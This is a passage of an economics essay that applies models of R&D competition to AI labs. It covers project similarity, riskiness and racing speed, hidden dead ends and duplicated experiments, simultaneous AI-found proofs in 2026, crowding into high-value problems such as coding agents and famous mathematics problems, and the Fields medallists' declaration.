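AI labs can catch up quickly, as DeepSeek did with R1. How much this weakens the bias toward similar projects depends on how much a lab can earn from a method that another lab discovered first.

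### Too fast and too risky

Dasgupta and Maskin use the same reasoning to ask whether competing firms move too fast or take too many risks. For both questions, they assume the two firms' results are independent, so correlation plays no part.

Proposition 4 concerns projects that cost more but offer better results as they move outwards. Competing firms choose projects with higher expected results than the efficient ones and spend too much on them. If a better result means an earlier one, they go too fast. Suppose a rival has a 0.6 chance of solving a problem worth $10 billion, and a firm can spend $500 million to raise its own chance from 0.5 to 0.6. If ties are split evenly, the firm's expected prize rises by $700 million, so it spends the money. But the chance that anyone solves the problem rises by only 0.04, which is worth $400 million to society, less than the firm spent. The other $300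 million of the firm's gain comes out of the rival's expected prize.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies this kind of race to AI labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to use to make its AI more capable. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months.

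Gan also separates the effect of the contest from the effect of the shared risk, which matters because each lab bears only part of the danger it adds. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, removing the contest first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. If it is 25 percent, removing the contest first closes 69 percent of the gap. The contest appears less important when the shared risk is removed first. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap in the 75 percent case and 44 percent in the 25 percent case.

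Gan takes the 18 months as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs choose that speed. The labs in the model cannot choose between different lines of research, so the model cannot be used to tell whether their projects are too similar.

Proposition 5 concerns projects with the same average result but different spreads. Dasgupta and Maskin find that competing firms take too much risk if

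1 + (x/f) × ∂f/∂x > 0,

where f(x) is the probability density of a result x, roughly how likely results near x are. In words, good results must not become rare too quickly as they get better. A uniform distribution, in which every result in a range is equally likely, meets the condition because f is flat.

Suppose firm 2 has chosen the project whose quality falls anywhere between 4 and 5, and firm 1 can choose either the same kind of project or one whose quality falls anywhere between 3 and 6. If firm 1 takes the wider gamble, firm 2 will sometimes win with a poor result and sometimes lose with an excellent one. Firm 2 loses more than it gains, because winning with an excellent result is worth more than winning with a poor one.

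| | Firm 1 chooses 4 to 5 | Firm 1 chooses 3 to 6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's expected prize | 2.33 | 2.61 | +0.28 |
| Firm 2's expected prize | 2.33 | 2.28 | −0.06 |
| Expected value of the better result | 4.67 | 4.89 | +0.22 |

Society also benefits from the riskier project, but by less than firm 1 does. If that project costs 0.25 more, firm 1 will still choose it and society will be worse off.

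Competing firms can choose projects that are both too similar and too risky. If two labs both spent their budgets on the same untested replacement for the transformer, each project would be very risky and the two would succeed or fail together. The incentives behind the two biases are also compatible. Choosing a project less like a rival's raises the rival's expected prize, so firms do too little of it, whereas choosing a riskier project lowers the rival's expected prize, so firms do too much of it. However, Dasgupta and Maskin prove the two results separately and do not show that both biases must appear in the same industry. They also leave open whether competition makes total research spending too high.

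The result about risk is the more disputed of the two. *Is the market biased against risky R&D?* (de Meza and Klette, 1986) supports it for patent races, finding that when invention times are distributed symmetrically, the market can take more risk than is best for society but never less. *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios* (Cabral, 1994) concludes instead that the market takes too little risk. Bulut and Moschini attribute the reversal to how firms share the market after their research is done, and note that projects are still too correlated in Cabral's model. *R&D Portfolio and Market Structure* (Kwon, 2010) also finds too little risky research among firms competing for several patents at once.

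### When being different costs nothing

Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, study a similar winner-take-all contest and find that neither firms nor society have any preference for correlation as such. In the 1984 version, firms choose how much weight to give different "knowledge bases", which affects both the riskiness of their research and its correlation with their rivals'.

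A firm's interests conflict with society's only when switching to a less similar project is costly, because the firm then pays the whole cost but gets half the benefit. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that if moving outwards on their line reduced correlation and changed nothing else, both firms and society would want the projects at opposite ends. In the example with results worth $4 billion or $10 billion, firm 1 would switch to an independent path if switching were free, because it would gain $0.75 billion, and society would gain $1.5 billion.

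### How well the assumptions fit AI labs

Pursuing unusual ideas does seem to be costly for an AI lab. A competitor that kept using full attention avoided the thousands of trial runs that MiniMax spent on its linear-attention design. Testing an unusual idea at a small scale can be cheap, though, as Sutskever argues. The large costs come later, when a lab must test whether the idea still works in a model as big as its rivals'. A new company might even find an unusual idea less expensive than trying to match the leaders at scaling, so the cheapest choice need not be the same for every lab.

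There are also more than two labs. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement of September 2026, had six signatories according to Gan: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The number of labs greatly affects the incentive to switch paths. Suppose five labs are on the same path in the $4 billion or $10 billion example, so that each expects $1.4 billion. A lab that switches to an independent path has a one-in-four chance of being the only one with a $10 billion result, and it still has a one-in-five chance of winning any tie. Its expected prize rises by $1.8 billion to $3.2 billion. Society gains only $1.5 billion, because the other four labs lose a combined $0.3 billion.

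In a winner-take-all contest, leaving a path can be too attractive once enough labs are on it. If AI were such a contest, at least one lab would have had a strong reason to abandon the dominant recipe unless the alternatives were much worse or more expensive. The market does worse in Letina's many-firm model, where exactly one approach works, nobody knows which, and the approaches differ only in cost. Adding firms can increase both variety and duplication, but the market still invests too little in variety in a large class of cases where firms sell the same product.

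A single lab can also pursue several approaches at once. Farrell, Gilbert and Katz (2002), in *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity*, criticize models that allow only one project per firm, and they build on a result from Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*. Suppose each project costs $1 billion and independently has a 0.3 chance of success. A firm earns $10 billion if it is the only one to succeed, but price competition eliminates the profit if another firm also succeeds. An extra project therefore pays off only if every other project in the industry fails, no matter who owns the others. With three projects under way, a fourth is worth 0.3 × 0.7³ × $10 billion, or about $1.03 billion, but a fifth would be worth only $0.72 billion. The industry stops at four projects whether it has one firm or four.

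Farrell and colleagues show that this independence from the number of firms does not hold when competition is less intense. They also find that firms may diversify too much if they can block rivals from a line of research by getting there first. AI labs that rely on secrecy have little power to do this, since secrecy does not stop a rival from having the same idea. It is more relevant that each lab can run several projects. Final training runs took only a small part of OpenAI's R&D compute, so the company had plenty of room to spread its research across different approaches, though nobody outside knows how far it did.

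Dasgupta and Maskin keep the number of firms fixed because free entry can lead to too many or too few research teams for reasons unrelated to similarity. The number of AI developers has changed quickly. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists six founded between 2021 and 2023: Anthropic, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek, 01.AI and Moonshot. Entry adds variety when a newcomer such as Safe Superintelligence tries a different approach, but it mainly adds duplication when the newcomer builds another version of the dominant one.

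The assumption that the winner collects the full social value is clearly too strong for AI, since customers keep some of the benefit and several companies sell competing models at the same time. If the winner got only half the value of its result, firm 1 in the two-firm example would gain $0.375 billion from moving to the independent path, while society would still gain $1.5 billion, so too much similarity would become more likely. But the argument that firms move too fast would weaken. The firm that could raise its chance from 0.5 to 0.6 would gain only $350 million, less than society's $400 million, and might now do too little.

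The firms in the model also know every project on the line and each other's costs. AI labs know many of the alternatives to the dominant recipe, but a lab cannot deliberately avoid work that a rival hides. The model's firms all choose once, at the same time, while labs watch one another's releases and change course. A lab that has fallen behind may choose a less promising path because the leader is not on it, as Bulut and Moschini note of Cabral's later work on long races.

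## Repeated work and simultaneous discovery

The firms in Dasgupta and Maskin's model know what their rivals are working on, so they never repeat an experiment by accident. Real firms often do, because they announce their successes but not their failures. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, contrast two examples from mathematics. When Timothy Gowers invited mathematicians to work together on an unsolved problem on his blog, 27 people solved it in 37 days, partly because everyone could see which ideas had already failed. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for eight years, and published an old paper every six months so that colleagues wouldn't guess what he was doing.

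### Dead ends that firms keep to themselves

Akcigit and Liu's model has two firms and two lines of research. The risky line leads either to a discovery worth Π or to a dead end worth nothing, and both firms start with the same estimate, μ₀, of the chance that it leads to the discovery. The safe line leads to a smaller reward, π, and only its timing is uncertain. On average, a result on the risky line is worth more (μ₀Π > π). Results arrive randomly at a rate of λ₂ per month for the stronger firm and a lower rate, λ₁, for the weaker one. Only the first firm to succeed on a line earns its reward. Each firm works on one line at a time and cannot return to a line it has left. Both firms see any success, since a firm must patent or publish it to profit, but neither can see whether its rival has hit a dead end or which line the rival is on.

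If the two firms shared everything, both would work on the risky line until one of them got a result, and then both would move to the safe line. Competing firms also start on the risky line, but a firm that hits a dead end moves to the safe line without telling anyone, because it has that line to itself while its rival keeps working on the risky one. The rival then spends money looking for an answer the first firm already has.

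Secrecy also makes silence discouraging. The longer a firm goes without hearing of a success, the more likely it is that its rival has found a dead end and left. If the weaker firm has seen no result from either side by month t, its estimate that the line is good falls to

μ₀ / [1 + (1 − μ₀)λ₂t].

The estimate falls faster when the rival is faster, so the weaker firm loses confidence first. It eventually switches to the safe line even if its rival has found nothing. With full information it would have stayed, because in this model a lack of results is not evidence of whether the original line is good.

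Akcigit and Liu give an example based on drug development. A risky drug has a 17 percent chance of being good, in which case it would be worth $1.4 billion, and a safe drug is worth $87 million. After 36 months with no announcement, the weaker firm's estimate of the chance that the risky drug is good has dropped to 5.6 percent. At those odds, the risky drug is worth about $79 million, and the prospect of working on the safe drug afterwards adds about $8 million. A result on the risky drug is now worth no more than one on the safe drug, so the firm leaves the risky line.

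| | Competing firms | Firms that share everything |
|---|---|---|
| Research time per successful risky drug, both firms together | 14.9 years | 11 years |
| Research spending per successful risky drug | $499 million | $382 million |
| Weaker firm's average time on the risky line, per attempt | 16.1 months | 10.9 months |
| Stronger firm's average time on the risky line, per attempt | 13.8 months | 10.9 months |

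Repeated dead ends account for nearly all of the firms' lost profit. The weaker firm gives up early in only about 12 percent of attempts. Any delay to a good drug would also hurt patients, but the profit figures don't include that harm.

The loss hardly depends on how much the safe line is worth. Even if its net return is only $1, the firms hide their dead ends and lose $19.3 million, 12 percent of what they could have earned together. This result depends on the assumption that a firm gains nothing by disclosing a failure. With $1 at stake, a firm would surely publish for a little prestige. Under Akcigit and Liu's remedy, a firm that reports a dead end to a third party collects a payment from its rival. In the $1 case, 50 cents is enough. If the safe line offers a net return of $10 million, the payments rise to $4.7 million for the weaker firm and $1.8 million for the stronger one, still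 far below the $22 million that sharing would save. The firms need the third party because a buyer who has already seen the information has no reason to pay for it.

### Secrecy at the AI labs

A closed AI lab might spend months learning that a new kind of memory fails in large models, then return to scaling up the dominant approach while its rivals keep working on the idea. The lab has a lot at stake in the dominant approach, so a little prestige may not persuade it to publish the failure. A scheme that pays labs to publish failures would also be hard to run, because a training run may have failed only because the engineers made a mistake.

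Unlike the firms in the model, AI labs hide many of their successes too, so rivals can repeat successful experiments as well as failed ones. Labs also learn less from silence, because a lab that hears nothing about an idea cannot tell whether others have dropped it or are using it. AI labs probably repeat more work than Akcigit and Liu's drug companies do, and have less reason to abandon an idea early. A large lab can also shrink a doubtful project without closing it.

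### What repeated experiments might cost

Nobody outside the labs knows how many experiments they repeat, so outsiders can only estimate what different amounts of overlap would cost. Subtracting the cost of serving customers from Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 leaves roughly $6 billion for R&D, or $12 billion a year. Suppose final training runs take 10 percent of this, about OpenAI's share in 2024, and the rest is split evenly between experiments that test ideas and other work, such as synthetic data and unreleased models. Anthropic would then spend about $5.4 billion a year on experiments.

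The table assumes that every lab spends this much. Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2025 was close to the average for the five leading US developers, though the others may devote less of theirs to research. The table also assumes that a certain share of each lab's experiments matches experiments at all the other labs in the group, so that only one lab needed to run them. The last column assumes that labs would still have to run half of the repeats to check that results hold in their own systems.

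| Share of experiments that match | Avoidable cost, two labs | Avoidable cost, five labs | Five labs, if half the repeats are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.5 billion | $2.2 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 25% | $1.4 billion | $5.4 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 50% | $2.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $5.4 billion |

The result depends heavily on which labs overlap. If each matching experiment is run at only two of the five labs, the $5.4 billion in the middle row falls to $3.4 billion. But Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 was more than twice its quarterly average for the first half, so the amounts may already be much larger. The figures also exclude researchers' time, which may be scarcer than chips. Labs that stopped repeating one another's work would probably spend the money on other experiments, so the real loss is what those experiments would have found.

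### Two proofs in one day

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. The problem concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number, the determinant and the permanent. Both multiply the entries in every possible selection of one entry from each row and column, then add up the products. Before adding, the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign, while the permanent leaves them unchanged. There is a fast method for the determinant, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size. In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications is fast for the permanent.

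Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps is at least n raised to a power proportional to (log n)^(1/3). The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that OpenAI's bound is weaker. In the same form, its power is proportional to (log n)^(1/4). Both powers grow without limit, so either proof settles Valiant's conjecture. But because Anthropic's bound is higher, mathematicians could already have deduced OpenAI's result about the permanent from it that morning.

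A second proof could still have been valuable if its method was different, and early readers disagreed about how much the two methods differed. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow writes that Anthropic's proof splits the problem into two cases and settles one by diagonalization, a classic technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson's first impression was that both papers compress the problem and finish with diagonalization. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ in some key steps, whereas 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) says the companies took different approaches. If the key steps do differ, mathematicians have two sets of tools to try on related problems.

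OpenAI's proof added little confirmation, because Anthropic had already checked its own with Lean, a program that verifies every step. Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians had in mind, so a second team writing its own version provides some reassurance that it is.

OpenAI probably did not copy Anthropic's paper. 新智元 reports that the two papers were released 3 hours and 47 minutes apart, and OpenAI's came with 440,000 lines of Lean code, compared with 73,000 for Anthropic's. OpenAI had probably finished most of the work already and published once it no longer had a reason to wait. The same-day release is therefore stronger evidence about publicity than about when each lab found its proof.

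A month earlier, on 26 October, the same two companies had both announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Two labs that chose their release dates at random within a 30-day month would publish within a day of each other only about 7 percent of the time.

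Other results that autumn each came from a single company. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, mentions Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. These four results are too few to measure how similar the labs are, and they were selected for their fame. Even if they were typical, the fact that half of them had two solvers would not show that the labs think alike. Two independent labs would produce the same proportion if each had a two-thirds chance of solving any given problem. As AI gets better at mathematics, each lab's chance of solving a given problem rises, so Merton's "multiples" should become more common even if the labs work independently.

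### Two discoveries in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates. They don't say whether they found the same weaknesses, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the work was duplicated.

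If the weaknesses are different, the second discovery was new. If they are the same, it was still a useful warning, because it was evidence that the first lab's success was not a fluke. Suppose that after the first discovery, experts think the weakness is equally likely to be easy to find, with an 80 percent chance that any similar lab would find it within a year, or hard to find, with a 10 percent chance. They would then give a third lab, perhaps one working for a hostile government, a 45 percent chance. If a second lab finds the weakness independently, the probability that it is easy to find rises to 89 percent and the third lab's chance rises to 72 percent. This higher chance is a good reason to replace the vulnerable systems sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch to newer cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

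Failed attacks are also useful in cryptography because, according to the joint statement, cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". A second team that fails to break a system gives users more reason to trust it, provided that they hear about the failure, whereas in most research a second team that reaches the same dead end has wasted its time.

### How results travel between labs

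Labs repeat less work when they know more about what others have done, but the same knowledge can make their next projects more alike. Papers and open weights save other developers much of the search for a good design. They also spread any flaw in that design, so more models may fail in the same way.

Staff who change jobs bring knowledge of what didn't work, which papers usually leave out. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes several moves in the summer of 2026. Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, the Nobel laureate John Jumper left it for Anthropic, and Lilian Weng left the neolab Thinking Machines, reportedly to rejoin OpenAI. Axios describes the frontier labs as a single, tightly connected ecosystem that hires from the same small pool of people. A recruit who knows that an idea failed elsewhere can save a team months. The recruit also brings opinions about which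 ideas are promising, and may leave behind an unusual project that nobody else can continue. Companies try to limit what new employees pass on. Apple, for example, is suing OpenAI, alleging that it used Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from prospective hires.

News of secret results can still spread through rumours. On 27 November, eight days before the joint statement, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that he had "specific information" about a coming breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes. He had also heard many vaguer rumours, which he took seriously because earlier ones about the labs' mathematics had often been right. A rumour like this can lead rival labs to work on the same problem, but each must still do all the work because the rumour doesn't reveal the method. o1 had much the same effect on reasoning RL.

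Researchers who have never met may get similar ideas if they ask the same AI model. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that a PhD student at MIT and a pair of cryptographers in the University of California system both used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, in different ways, to prove the same result. A lab could have this problem internally if it hands more of its research to copies of its own model. Sutskever told Patel that he expected diminishing returns from many copies of himself at one company, because "you want people who think differently".

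Mandler (2011) argues in *Maximizing the value of science* that poor communication can sometimes help research. By the late 1960s, many particle physicists had given up on quantum field theory in favour of a fashionable alternative called the bootstrap model. A group in the Soviet Union, far from the centre of this trend, kept working on a type of field theory that later became part of the standard model of particle physics.

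In Mandler's model, scientists take turns choosing the project with the highest expected value. Follow-ups to a successful project look better than an untested field, so scientists who know about every success rarely start anything new. Suppose ten scientists can each do a follow-up project worth 1. One of them could instead open a new field, where the first project is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10. If it is worth 10, the other nine can do follow-ups worth 10 each. If it is worth −10, they can still do the follow-ups worth 1. Opening the field raises the expected total from 10 to 49.5, but the scientist who opens it gives up a sure 1 for an average of 0. A scientist who didn't know about the existing field might open the new one anyway.

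Mandler leaves duplication out, so the model cannot show whether the extra variety would be worth the repeated work. Much depends on whether labs hear about successes or failures. Labs move toward an approach when they hear it has worked and away from it when they hear it has failed, and competing companies have reason to advertise their successes and hide their failures. But publishing failures won't always make labs more varied, since in Akcigit and Liu's model it sends both firms to the safe line of research at the same time.

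### When repeating work is worthwhile

Akcigit and Liu treat the discovery of a dead end as conclusive, but an AI experiment can fail because of a bug, a poor setting or the wrong size of model. MiniMax gave up on linear attention, but Alibaba and Moonshot have since released large models that rely on it. If both had treated MiniMax's decision as conclusive, they would have missed designs that they evidently consider worth using.

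Suppose an idea has a 20 percent chance of being good, and a test wrongly rejects a good idea 30 percent of the time. After one failed test, the idea still has a 7 percent chance of being good. If a good idea is worth $1 billion, a second test with independent errors is worth about $49 million, so a lab should run it if it costs $10 million. A lab that repeats the test with the same code and settings would probably repeat any mistake.

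Researchers may also refuse to believe a published failure. Patel mentioned to Sutskever that DeepSeek's R1 paper had reported difficulties with value functions, which estimate how well an attempt is going before it is finished. Sutskever replied that this sounded like a "lack of faith in deep learning" and that he fully expected value functions to be useful. A lab that ignores DeepSeek's warning will benefit if he is right, but otherwise several labs may each run into the same difficulty.

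A lab also needs some experience with a problem to use other people's solutions, an ability economists call absorptive capacity. DeepSeek published its method for training R1 in January 2025, yet MiniMax did not release its reasoning model M1 until June. Product schedules may explain some of that delay, but a company also has to build the training systems and learn how to fix them. Some of what looks like duplication is labs gaining this experience, and a lab that skipped it might be unable to follow the next paper either.

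Customers benefit from duplication when it leads to competition. Sutskever told Patel that when one company makes an advance, others usually scramble to produce something similar and push prices down. If 100 million people valued an AI assistant at between $20 and $100 a month, spread evenly, and each cost $20 a month to serve, a single seller would charge $60 and serve half of them, creating $3 billion a month in value for itself and its customers. A rival with an identical product could drive the price down to $20, so that everyone buys and the total rises to $4 billion. Dasgupta and Maskin's test would leave out this gain because it counts only the better of two results. However, the extra $1 billion comes from having a second seller, and customers would gain just as much if that seller had been able to skip the experiments its rival already knew would fail.

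## Crowding into the most rewarding problems

In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, two firms have already settled on a problem and choose only how to approach it. Companies also choose which problems to work on, and they can get that wrong too. An AI lab chooses a problem when it decides to build a coding agent, and an approach when it decides between linear and sparse attention. Four labs could take four different approaches to one problem while nobody works on another that is nearly as valuable.

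### Four labs and two problems

Suppose solving problem A is worth 100 and solving problem B is worth 60. Each of four labs picks one problem and has a ½ chance of solving it, independently of the others. If several labs solve the same problem, one of them, chosen at random, gets the whole prize. With n labs on a problem worth V, the chance that at least one solves it is 1 − (½)ⁿ, so each lab expects V × [1 − (½)ⁿ]/n.

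| Labs on A and B | Expected prize for each lab on A | Expected prize for each lab on B | Expected total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 23.4 | – | 93.75 |
| 3 and 1 | 29.2 | 30.0 | 117.5 |
| 2 and 2 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 120 |
| 1 and 3 | 50.0 | 17.5 | 102.5 |

If the labs start evenly split, a lab on B can raise its expected prize from 22.5 to 29.2 by moving to A. After that, no lab can gain by moving, so three labs end up on A and the total expected prize is 117.5, compared with 120 under the even split. The lab that moves gains 6.7 and the one left on B gains 7.5, but the two labs already on A lose 16.7 between them.

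That loss is only about 2 percent, but it can be much larger if B is less rewarding. If B is worth 45, all four labs choose A, for a total of 93.75, whereas moving one of them to B would give 110. No lab then works on B, even though it is worth almost half as much as A. These losses don't depend on the labs having similar approaches, since each lab succeeds or fails independently. If the labs on A also shared an approach, the second and third would add even less.

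### Solving good problems too soon

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, extend this reasoning to many problems and a fixed supply of researchers. Researchers spread out until the average return per researcher is the same on every problem. Society would do best if the return from adding one more researcher were the same on every problem. In a standard patent race, where each researcher has a constant chance of success per month, the number of researchers on a problem worth z is proportional to

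z/z₀ − 1 in the market, and √(z/z₀) − 1 in the efficient allocation.

Here z₀ is the value at which a problem is just worth working on, and it is lower in the efficient case. A problem worth 16 times z₀ attracts five times as many researchers as one worth 4 times z₀ in the market, but only three times as many in the efficient allocation. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that the efficient allocation is worth at most about 20 percent more than the market's for the range of problem values they try.

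The loss can be far larger when researchers move on to new problems after solving old ones, because a good problem that nobody solves this year will still be there next year. Hopenhayn and Squintani give an example with two researchers, two periods, and two problems worth 3 and 1. In each period, one researcher has a 3/8 chance of solving a problem alone, and two working on the same problem have a 1/2 chance between them. The expected value of the first period is 1.5 whether both work on the better problem or they take one each. But taking one each makes the better problem more likely to remain for the second period, which raises that period's expected value from 1.00 to 1.05.

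Society would therefore prefer them to split up, but neither researcher wants to take the lesser problem. Whoever took it would expect 0.90 over the two periods, compared with 1.25 from joining the race. Half the benefit of saving a good problem for later goes to the rival, and with many researchers, almost all of it goes to others.

In a version where new problems keep arriving, researchers must pay a cost c to switch after somebody solves the problem they are on. The number on a problem worth z is then

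m(z) = (z − z₀)/c.

Suppose the least valuable problem that anyone works on is worth $20 million, and it costs $1 million to move a team. A problem worth $100 million attracts 80 teams. When one of them solves it, all 80 have to move, which costs $80 million and leaves society with $20 million. Every problem then yields no more than the least valuable one, a result economists call rent dissipation.

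Using estimates of patent values to set the value of problems, Hopenhayn and Squintani roughly calculate that the market achieves about 28 percent of the value that an efficient allocation of researchers would. The figure falls to 17 percent as the switching cost approaches zero, because more researchers crowd into the best problems when switching is easier. However, the market is efficient in the special case where switching costs nothing and twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. Everyone should then work on the best problem and then on the next best, which is what the market does. Hopenhayn and Squintani also note that rushing into the best problems does less harm if solving good problems tends to lead to new good ones.

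The bias toward the most rewarding problems arises because nobody owns an unsolved problem. An owner would limit the number of teams working on it, but a patent covers only the solution. Higher pay for inventors would not fix this, since the bias exists even when they receive the full social value of their work.

### Quick wins and captured value

Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, identify two other ways firms choose the wrong problems. They race to make easy but less valuable discoveries, and they work on difficult inventions when they can keep more of the value.

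A race can lead labs to choose a quick project over a more valuable slow one. Suppose two labs could serve the same customers with a quick invention worth 60 or a slow one worth 100, and that customers stay with whichever invention arrives first. If both labs work on the slow one, each expects 50. A lab that switches to the quick one gets 60 and leaves its rival with nothing, so both labs switch. Each then expects 30, and society gets 60 instead of 100.

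The second problem arises even without a race. Suppose an easy invention has an 80 percent chance of success, a hard one has a 40 percent chance, and each would be worth 100 to society. Rivals can copy the easy one, so its inventor would keep only 20 of that value, while the inventor of the hard one would keep 60. A firm would then expect to earn 16 from the easy invention and 24 from the hard one, so it would choose the hard one, even though the easy one has twice the expected value to society.

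More money can make the first distortion worse. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, argue that higher payoffs attract more firms, and that the extra competition shifts effort towards quicker, less promising projects. They estimate that an efficient response to Covid-19 would have had 74 percent more firms developing vaccines and 17 percent more pursuing new compounds. If the same happens in AI, heavy investment could speed up research while worsening the choice of problems.

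### What competition does to the approaches

In 1998, the US Department of Justice blocked a merger between the aircraft makers Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, partly because it feared that two suppliers would try fewer approaches than three. Letina built his model to study such cases. In the model, only one approach succeeds, and every firm that developed it gets the innovation.

For example, suppose three firms can choose among ten equally promising approaches that cost $1 million, $2 million and so on up to $10 million. A firm that innovates alone earns $90 million, and the other two earn nothing. If nobody innovates, each earns $15 million from its old product. Developing an approach that nobody else is trying has an expected gain of 0.1 × ($90 million − $15 million) = $7.5 million, so some firm will try each approach that costs $7 million or less. A second firm joins only if its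 share of the profits would be large enough to justify the cost.

| | Mild competition | Fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per firm if nobody innovates | $15 million | $5 million |
| Profit per innovator if two innovate | $45 million | $25 million |
| Profit per innovator if three innovate | $25 million | $5 million |
| Approaches that at least one firm tries | 7 | 8 |
| Approaches that two or more firms try | 4 | 2 |
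| Total research spending | $41 million | $39 million |

Fierce competition makes the old product less profitable, so firms try harder to find something new. It also makes an innovation less profitable when rivals have it too, so firms avoid each other's approaches. Total spending falls slightly in this example but could rise with other numbers. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) lists several other models in which competition increases variety and reduces duplication.

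In Letina's model, by contrast, a merger reduces both variety and duplication unless it makes the merged firm more efficient. Less duplication also has a downside for customers, who pay lower prices when two firms have the same innovation.

By this reasoning, a price war among AI labs should make their methods more varied. But it would not necessarily lead any lab to work on a neglected problem, because Letina's model covers only different approaches to the same problem.

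### Famous problems in mathematics

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems for which mathematicians offered $1 million prizes in 2000. About a week later, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration against the way AI companies were using mathematics, as Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) reproduces the text. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, according to *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

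The medallists object to companies treating famous problems as a benchmark. They write that a solution used to be a sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. AI companies often rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or full credit to earlier work.

Part of this complaint is that companies put too much effort into solving problems and too little into explaining the solutions. This resembles Bryan and Lemus's second distortion, because a company keeps the publicity from a famous proof while most of the benefit of a clear explanation goes to others. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Cohn (2026) argues that understanding also has practical value, because people who lack it cannot work out which questions they need answered.

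The medallists also worry that a rapid succession of answers "could destroy fertile ground". Hopenhayn and Squintani value an unsolved problem because someone can solve it later, whereas the medallists value it because people learn by trying to solve it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed but discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that helped him when he later studied the subject.

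Gowers agrees with much of the declaration but rejects its ranking of goals. Many mathematicians, including him, mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means of doing so. The economist Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, doubts that much has been lost. Mathematicians had worked on Navier–Stokes since the 1850s, so he expects they have already learned its lessons. Students can also still attempt a problem that someone else has solved. He adds that mathematicians set the benchmark themselves when they offered the prizes.

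Gowers's childhood story supports only half of Gans's argument. He learned something from Fermat's problem even though it was more than three centuries old. But he had started with a special case that Euler had proved some 200 years earlier, so he learned just as well from a solved problem. He didn't know it was solved, however, and Gans admits that people are less motivated once the prize is gone.

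Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs, as they already do with human proofs too long for one person to absorb. Google DeepMind is one of the companies that would benefit if others did this work.

OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen some of the same problems, as their simultaneous proofs show. But there are so few famous problems that labs looking for publicity would often choose the same ones even if they spent little on mathematics. Nobody outside the labs knows how much computing power they devote to mathematics. Hopenhayn and Squintani suspect that prizes and career concerns push academics towards "a small set of high-profile breakthroughs", and AI labs seem to have a similar incentive.

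A lab can easily move its AI agents from one conjecture to another, which brings mathematics closer to the special case where crowding is harmless. However, two labs that keep their partial results secret will often prove the same intermediate steps, so they are unlikely to find a proof twice as fast as one lab would.

### Why so many labs build coding agents

The labs have an obvious financial reason to work on coding agents, since businesses already pay programmers and an agent that does some of their work has a large market. The financial reason to work on mathematics is less obvious because hardly anyone buys proofs of old conjectures, though a famous proof may attract customers indirectly.

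Benchmarks help to explain both, since work that a computer can grade suits reasoning RL and produces scores that are easy to advertise. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, researchers crowd into easy problems as well as valuable ones because they care about the expected return on their time. But benchmarks can't fully explain the focus on coding agents, because labs have kept improving these agents even though the best models are now hard to tell apart on SWE-bench Verified.

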